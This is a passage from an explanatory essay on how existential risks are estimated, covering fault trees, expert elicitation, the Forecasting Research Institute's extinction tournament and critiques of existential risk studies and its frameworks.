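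About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without a specific model, data or argument behind it. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanoes is higher than most other estimates, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Beard and colleagues thought reputation was the main reason so few researchers explained their reasoning or stated their uncertainty. Experts sound less credible when they admit to being unsure, and their mistakes are easier to find when they set out every step.

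Seth Baum, who had surveyed research on asteroid risk, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), building on the review more than disputing it. He pointed out that easier methods tended to give worse results, a pattern visible in the table. He also argued that researchers can't separate the probability of an existential catastrophe from the severity of the events that might cause it, especially when several disasters overlap or unfold at different speeds. Because decision makers need the probability only some of the time, he argued that analysts should start from a real decision.

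### Extrapolation and fault trees

The simplest way to estimate extinction risk is to extrapolate from a record of smaller events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries this with about 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a regular curve, and extending that curve to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation extends the curve by another factor of 10 million. If the frequency of attacks fell by an extra factor of two with each further tenfold rise in deaths, the estimate would fall by a factor of 2⁷, or 128.

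A short record without a disaster, such as the eighty years since the first nuclear weapons, is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, suggests counting near misses too. For example, asteroids that pass close to the Earth are evidence of how often one will hit it.

Extrapolation needs a record of similar events. For an unprecedented disaster, analysts can instead use a fault tree, which splits the disaster into steps they can estimate separately. Suppose a nuclear war could start by accident if, in the same year, a false alarm occurs (50%), staff fail to recognise it (1%), and a leader orders a launch (10%). All three must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 0.05%. If an unauthorised launch is a second route, with a 0.01% chance, the analyst adds the probabilities of the two routes and gets about 0.06%, or 1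 in 1,700 a year. Analysts can also use the tree to compare ways of reducing the risk. In this example, halving the chance that staff miss a false alarm would reduce the risk more than eliminating unauthorised launches would.

The steps may be linked, as with the five layers of climate risk, so the analyst has to estimate each step's probability given the steps before it. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next. An international crisis could similarly make false alarms, misjudgements and launches more likely at once. Bayesian networks extend fault trees to handle such links, but the analyst must supply a probability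 for every link. At the time of their review, Beard and colleagues knew of nobody who had used one to study existential risk directly.

Even a simple chain of probabilities leaves a lot of room for judgement. Two groups of scientists used the same model to estimate the chance that risky influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

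### Asking experts

The alternative is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. In a basic survey, researchers ask many specialists for a probability and report the median. Using the median reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of mistakes that most of the group share.

The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, adds discussion. Experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Other methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This weighting works poorly for extinction, because nobody knows whether skill at short-term questions carries over to events without precedent.

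How researchers phrase the question also affects the answers. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many rejected the idea at first. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what properties such a disease would need. After these questions, the experts gave fairly similar estimates, and only one still called it impossible. They did not want Manheim to quote them, because they thought even discussing such an event could damage their reputations.

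Forecasting tournaments select people by their track record. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to predict world events and found that a few, called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than the rest and could outperform intelligence professionals. But their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accepted that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Later that year, Karger and Tetlock helped run a tournament with a different design.

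### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, some about the next two years and others about the year 2100.

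Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed their reasons in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Teams also wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates.

The organisers could pay people for accuracy on short-term questions, but not for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be left to be paid. For questions about the years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. They also offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

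The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table shows the extinction estimates by cause. The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, except in the last row, which combines specialists from all fields.

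| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from causes other than human activity at 0.0043%. Their estimates for separate causes add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction overall. Medians needn't add up, and the overall estimate may include causes nobody asked about, but the gap is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as exact.

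The pathogen row is the least reliable because only seven biological specialists answered the final survey. The organisers had kept the pathogen question out of the team debates in case participants came up with dangerous ideas. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with FRI, warns that the specialists are unlikely to represent their field. The experts as a whole and the superforecasters both considered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction.

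### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, report that after months of debate neither group had "materially moved the other's views". They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each new argument impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

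The format may have made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers spread the debate over too many questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. In his account, quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he noticed no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Many experts also lost interest. One reader commenting on FRI's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

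Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to do all human work had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports in FRI's account of the AI forecasts that, among those who answered this later survey, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

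The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller, more focused debate for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, bringing together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 150 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of all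 forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecaster. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had given to four results that AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
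| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts had given these results a probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI don't establish that they are also right about extinction. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median prediction was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In both fields the experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which was more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

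FRI also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the short-term results give almost no help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. More questions will have answers in 2030, but many of these may not help either, because people who disagreed about extinction often made similar predictions for the next few years.

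Forecasting has also become much cheaper since the tournament. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Models could therefore answer thousands of questions about possible early signs of a catastrophe. But like people, they get no feedback on forecasts of extinction itself.

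### The case against the numbers

Even if humanity survived AI until 2100, that would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. A forecaster who put the risk at 3% gave survival a 97% chance, and one who put it at 0.38% gave it a 99.62% chance, so survival would favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

Reciprocal scoring was meant to get around this problem, and people who did well at it gave lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight.

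Small changes in how a question is worded can also change estimates enormously. FRI surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less affected, but FRI did not test them in this way.

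Uncertainty can push estimates up. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Common sense rules out most absurd answers to a question about a country's population, but an estimate of a very small probability can be wrong by a factor of a million and still sound reasonable.

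The selection of experts could also explain some of the gap between them and the superforecasters. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes the subject seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of argument may have been unusual in other ways. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a later study of nuclear war, also found experts more worried than superforecasters. The experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, but the study's organisers said it had few participants from government or the military.

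A figure such as 0.074% is an estimate, though it looks like a measurement. The model-error formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders is a useful check on it, because an estimate that small is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. titotal concludes that such numbers are more likely to confuse people than inform them.

### The case for stating them anyway

Governments that refuse to state a probability still assume one, because their spending implies it, as Posner's calculation showed. Stating the probability makes that assumption explicit.

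A stated number is also much easier for other people to check and correct than a vague statement that experts are "concerned". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that asks experts to forecast the effects of AI. titotal found an error in how its report had presented one of the questions, and a comment under the post thanks the institute for correcting both the report and the post.

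Researchers already use the tournament's results. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats them as the best available forecasts of biological catastrophes, while noting that they may be wrong. This is reasonable as long as the analyst shows how the conclusion changes when the experts' figures replace the superforecasters'.

### When a tenfold disagreement matters

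Suppose a country of 70 million people is considering a programme that would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction this century. One adviser puts that risk at 1% and another at 0.1%. If we count only the country's present population, the programme would save an expected 7,000 lives on the first estimate and 700 on the second. If the government values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £14 billion or £1.4 billion.

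| Cost of the programme | Adviser who says 1% | Adviser who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| £500 million | Approve | Approve |
| £5 billion | Approve | Reject |
| £20 billion | Reject | Reject |

The advisers disagree about the programme only if it costs between £1.4 billion and £14 billion. At £500 million they would all support it without having to agree on the probability, which illustrates Baum's point that a decision may not need an exact one. A government that rejected the programme at that price because the risk was unknowable would be acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 2,800. However, if the advisers' estimates differed by a factor of 750,000, as the public's did when the wording changed, they would be almost useless for setting a budget, because the advisers would disagree about any programme costing between about £19,000 and £14 billion.

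The ratios between risks matter more than the absolute figures when dividing a fixed budget. Superforecasters and experts both thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, although the experts' estimates for each were seven or eight times higher. If a given sum would reduce either risk by the same proportion, both groups should spend it on AI. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, both gave AI the largest share.

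The answer can change if the goal is to prevent catastrophes that leave survivors. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. When FRI asked them after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, they gave the largest share to nuclear war.

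## Existential risk studies: its own methods and its critics

The organisers of the forecasting tournament found some of their experts through organisations that work on existential risk. The evidence to the Lords on Britain's risk register and much of *Climate Endgame* came from researchers at one Cambridge centre. The founders of existential risk studies thought older disciplines had neglected extinction, but critics, several of whom work in the field, say it has itself overlooked much of what researchers in those disciplines had learned about risk.

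### How the field formed

SJ Beard and Emile Torres tell the history of existential risk studies in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). Writers imagined a natural end of humanity long before scientists studied one. Lord Byron described a lifeless Earth in a poem of 1816, and ten years later Mary Shelley published a novel about the sole survivor of a plague. After the Second World War, scientists began to warn about dangers from particular technologies. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that radioactive particles from a nuclear war might end the human race, and the biologist Rachel Carson later campaigned against pesticides. Each group focused on its own danger, so hardly anyone compared the dangers or asked what they had in common.

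Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves. The first began in the early 2000s among transhumanists, who hoped that AI and biotechnology would make human lives far better but feared that the same technologies might destroy humanity first. Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped all the dangers together as existential risks, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

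The second wave came with effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time by looking for problems that are important, neglected and solvable. Many decided that the risk of extinction was all three. The movement brought recruits and a great deal of money, and helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million and spent $196 million on possible risks from AI. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that some people kept their criticism to themselves for fear that the money would go elsewhere.

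In the third wave, from the late 2010s, researchers joined the field from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Many of them had no interest in transhumanism, and some were hostile to it. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. She said it gave much less attention to slow risks that are harder to classify, such as soil erosion and water shortages.

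The waves overlap, and many researchers belong to more than one. Bostrom himself contributed to all three. His institute closed in April 2024.

### Why the lost future came first

Bostrom based his early priorities on the argument that, if future lives count as much as present ones, the worst thing about extinction is that it prevents all later generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years. Bostrom's figures, which allow for settling other star systems and for simulated minds, are many orders of magnitude larger.

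Even with Sagan's number, a small chance of extinction can be as bad as a certain catastrophe. Suppose a war kills 90% of the 8 billion people now alive, or 7.2 billion, and the survivors rebuild. Extinction would mean the loss of about 500 trillion lives, counting future generations, so a 1 in 70,000 chance of it is as bad as that war happening for certain. Bostrom likewise called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none had changed humanity's long-term fate. His rule for altruists was to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, and he thought spending on lesser causes was often inefficient.

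However, the example assumes that the survivors are certain to recover. If there is a 1% chance that they never do, the war causes an additional expected loss of 5 trillion lives, about 700 times the number it kills directly. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a strong reason to study survivable catastrophes and what determines recovery, topics the first wave mostly neglected.

Very large numbers also cause problems for expected value reasoning. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. If the victim thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that this is true, the offer is worth a million happy days on average, or about 2,700 years. Anyone who only maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. Defenders of the field usually answer that the dangers they work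 on, especially AI, are far more likely than the wizard's claim is to be true. That is a good reason to work on AI, but it leaves open how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it.

Other philosophers reject the premise about future lives. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause rather than the billions of births it would prevent. On that view, a catastrophe that kills 90% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction, and the field's early order of priorities no longer holds, although most of the dangers it studies would still deserve attention.

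### Contested values in the definition

The fullest criticism of the first two waves came from two researchers in the field, Zoe Cremer at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp, who later led *Climate Endgame*, at the Cambridge one. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They used this term for a combination of transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future.

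Cremer and Kemp objected that these values were part of the definition of the subject. In 2013 Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, by which he meant roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. A fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would find that hard to accept.

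Toby Ord defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential but left "potential" open, because he wanted people to make the world safe first and then take as long as they needed to decide what future they wanted. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to something they have not defined. This objection is only partly convincing. A fire brigade can protect a house without knowing what the family plans to do with it, and Cremer and Kemp conceded that almost everyone would rule out some futures, such as a nuclear winter. Their objection is stronger where protecting one future closes off another, as with a permanent ban on advanced AI, which some people would see as safety and others as lost potential.

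Some critics recommended that researchers study the ethics of extinction separately from its likelihood. This would make risk estimates clearer. For example, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, but journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower outcome.

Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people shared the field's moral outlook. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. The founders' views were clearly unusual, but experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public is less opposed to them than one would expect from these figures, since most participants found extinction uniquely bad once they pictured a very good future for the survivors.

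Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular view may still be right, but they were concerned that a small and wealthy group was advising governments on matters that affect everyone. The best answer is to argue for prevention on widely shared grounds. Shulman and Thornley later did this using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting mostly the lives of people already born. Philosophy matters much more to the choice between preventing extinction and preventing lesser catastrophes.

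### Arbitrary lines between dangers

Ord distinguishes direct risks, which could cause an existential catastrophe themselves, from "risk factors", which make one more likely. Cremer and Kemp thought nobody understood societies well enough to make this distinction. In practice, they argued, a danger counts as direct if someone can tell a complete story in which it kills everybody. This favours speculative dangers, because there is less evidence to contradict the story. Researchers know enough about climate change to say which of its effects would leave survivors, but they know much less about an AI system that nobody has built.

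In one of their examples, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out over time, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. On its own, the programme doesn't look like a global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or a solar storm stopped the flights for long enough, all the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly, when people were least able to cope. An assessor who studied war, spraying and warming separately would miss this risk.

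Cremer and Kemp blamed such gaps on a failure to use existing research. Climate scientists and disaster researchers had long separated hazard from exposure and vulnerability, and had started to include the risks created by people's responses. Most books on existential risk instead went through a list of hazards. Their criticism was largely fair in 2021, though Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the same division to AI a year later.

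Their remedy for speculation is less convincing. They proposed a plausibility threshold to stop researchers from spending money on highly improbable or fictional events. Such a threshold must not reject dangers merely because they are new, or it would repeat the mistake of the risk registers that left out dangers with no recorded precedent.

### Proposals that could do harm

The most serious charge was that the field might make the world more dangerous. In a 2019 article, Bostrom concluded that if a new technology let small groups easily cause mass destruction, civilisation might need preventive policing and real-time surveillance of everyone. He described mandatory "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officials who could send drones or police to intervene. His 2002 paper had discussed pre-emptive strikes against countries that developed technologies capable of causing extinction.

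Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the threat of extinction as they had used terrorism, to justify emergency powers and then keep them. They cite a study of natural disasters of similar size and severity, in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when a disaster is already going badly.

Cremer and Kemp noted that Bostrom had published his hypothetical case in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. This was their answer to the possible defence that he was only exploring an idea. One of the implications was that the surveillance might have to be in place before the technology exists. That weakens the defence, because a government could then act on the argument without any evidence that the technology was coming.

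They also asked why the field so rarely proposed stopping a dangerous technology. Its usual advice was to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. Ord had warned that giving up all further progress would ensure humanity's destruction by natural risks. But based on how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 870 per century, so humanity could expect to survive natural risks for at least 87,000 years. That leaves plenty of time to learn how to deflect asteroids, even if people reject one dangerous technology.

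Restraint has some precedents. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have ended most research on them. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms with reversed molecular structures that might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. AI is probably a harder case, because companies and armies expect to gain much more from it.

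ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue against a general slowdown in growth, because long-run growth is likely to make societies richer and better able to pay for safety. Their argument has little force against banning a single technology whose dangers exceed its benefits.

Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to approve policies on existential risk. They cite theoretical work in which a diverse group outperforms a more uniform group of individually better problem solvers. The forecasting tournament gives this mixed support, since combining many forecasts improved accuracy but the educated public did much worse than the experts and superforecasters.

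Some effective altruists objected that voting would be a terrible way to fund neglected causes, since a cause is usually neglected because most people don't consider it important. The low rank that Americans gave extinction in the survey by Coleman and colleagues supports this objection. But it applies to research grants, while the clearest proposal in *Democratising Risk* concerned policies. A foundation can fund unpopular research without anyone's permission, but a government should need widespread public consent before it puts a camera on every citizen.

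### What could kill everyone

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of extinction separates exogenous dangers, which arise without people, from endogenous ones, which people cause or strongly influence. Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars are exogenous. Natural pandemics count as endogenous because they spread largely through contact between people, and between people and their environment.

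The geological record provides rough frequencies for many of the exogenous dangers, but most endogenous dangers have no comparable record. Enormous lava flows, for example, which probably contributed to three of the five great mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years, a chance of no more than about 1 in 200,000 per century.

Very few of the dangers look capable of killing everyone on their own. Infectious disease contributed to less than 4% of known species extinctions since 1500, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knew of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could end humanity. He also thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly. Dangers could combine, since a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid, but he thought total extinction would be very hard to cause even then.

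The split between natural and human-caused risks is more useful for judging the quality of the evidence than for identifying who can prevent the harm. People cannot stop a volcano from erupting, but they largely determine whether a famine follows. Seth Baum has made the related point that early humans, who survived for a long time, did not depend on the fragile systems that support modern societies. Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to include those systems, and the example of a large volcanic eruption illustrates how their methods differ.

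### One eruption, three methods

Shahar Avin and colleagues, in a 2018 paper that Beard and Hobson reprint, break every global catastrophe into three parts:

- A critical system fails. After a large eruption, the system is food production, because the particles block sunlight.
- The damage spreads around the world. Here it travels through the upper atmosphere. In other disasters it might spread through trade and computer networks, or copy itself as a virus does.
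- People fail to prevent or limit the harm. Nobody can stop an eruption, so the failures would be things like having no food that grows without sunlight.

Avin and colleagues group eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars, which are far apart on a list of hazards, because all three can darken the sky and the same emergency foods would help after any of them. Suppose the annual chance of a nuclear war large enough to do this is 1 in 1,000. The annual chance of an eruption the size of Tambora's is about 1 in 625, so a planner who considers only war would count less than 40% of the risk that justifies developing such foods.

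Avin and colleagues mapped eight dangers against the first two parts but found the third, the failures, too difficult to add because each danger then splits into many cases. For example, a pandemic that starts because nobody was checking farm animals requires different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak. This gap is significant because the failures are often the part that people can change.

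Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, also writing in 2018, drew on disaster research to treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and they divided vulnerability into four kinds. They criticized the field for looking for spectacular hazards and overlooking "boring apocalypses", in which ordinary weaknesses slowly cause a society to collapse.

| Kind of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example |
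|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | People need a steady supply of food |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | No warning system for very large eruptions |
| Active | Existing arrangements make things worse | The world relies on a few staple crops |
| Intended | Someone keeps the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning |

Only the first three apply to the eruption, but the last is a useful category because better engineering won't remove a weakness that somebody wants to keep.

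Exposure is how the hazard reaches the weakness. Another chapter of the anthology, by Lara Mani and colleagues, compares the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes. It finds that even a fairly small eruption near these sites could do worldwide harm. A list that ranks eruptions by size would put such an eruption near the bottom.

Liu and colleagues admit that their approach adds little for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics accident that destroys the Earth, because no society could withstand one. Their approach, like the similar formula Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for AI, can help planners find weaknesses but not rank them.

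Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues connect global catastrophe to research on systemic risk, the risk that a small failure spreads until a whole system breaks down. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, they argue that the global system itself contributes to the danger, and that early work on hazards neglected how that system can amplify a shock.

Amplification is easy to illustrate with grain. Suppose an eruption removes 5% of the grain on the world market. Governments take fright, and for every tonne that disappears they hold back another half a tonne of exports. This causes more alarm, and they hold back half as much again. If $s$ is the first loss and $f$ is the share that each round adds, the total is

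$$s + sf + sf^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-f}$$

For the same eruption, the market loses 10% of its grain if $f$ is 0.5 and 50% if $f$ is 0.9. If $f$ reaches 1, the losses keep growing until nobody is selling. A volcanologist who predicted the eruption perfectly still couldn't tell which of these would happen, because nobody knows $f$ in advance and it may change as governments panic.

### How much use the methods have had

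By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers together had 1,046 citations, and the paper by Liu and his co-authors had 24. Cremer and Kemp judged that the alternative frameworks had seldom been applied. Three years later, Beard and Hobson wrote that the work of Avin's team was foundational to much of the newer thinking and that the focus on vulnerability and exposure had been widely adopted. Beard and Hobson are not neutral, since they edited the book that reprints both papers, but the study of volcanoes and transport routes is a real application of the alternative frameworks.

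In 2018, Avin and colleagues called for more attention to several problems, including how societies would function if a pandemic forced people to limit contact. When Covid-19 arrived two years later, governments had to improvise an answer. It was a good choice of problem, but many specialists in infectious disease could have named it without the framework.

Researchers could run a stricter test without waiting for a global catastrophe. They could give one team of planners a list of hazards and another team one of these frameworks, ask both to find the weak points in a country's food or power supply, and see which team predicted more of the failures that occur in the next few ordinary emergencies.
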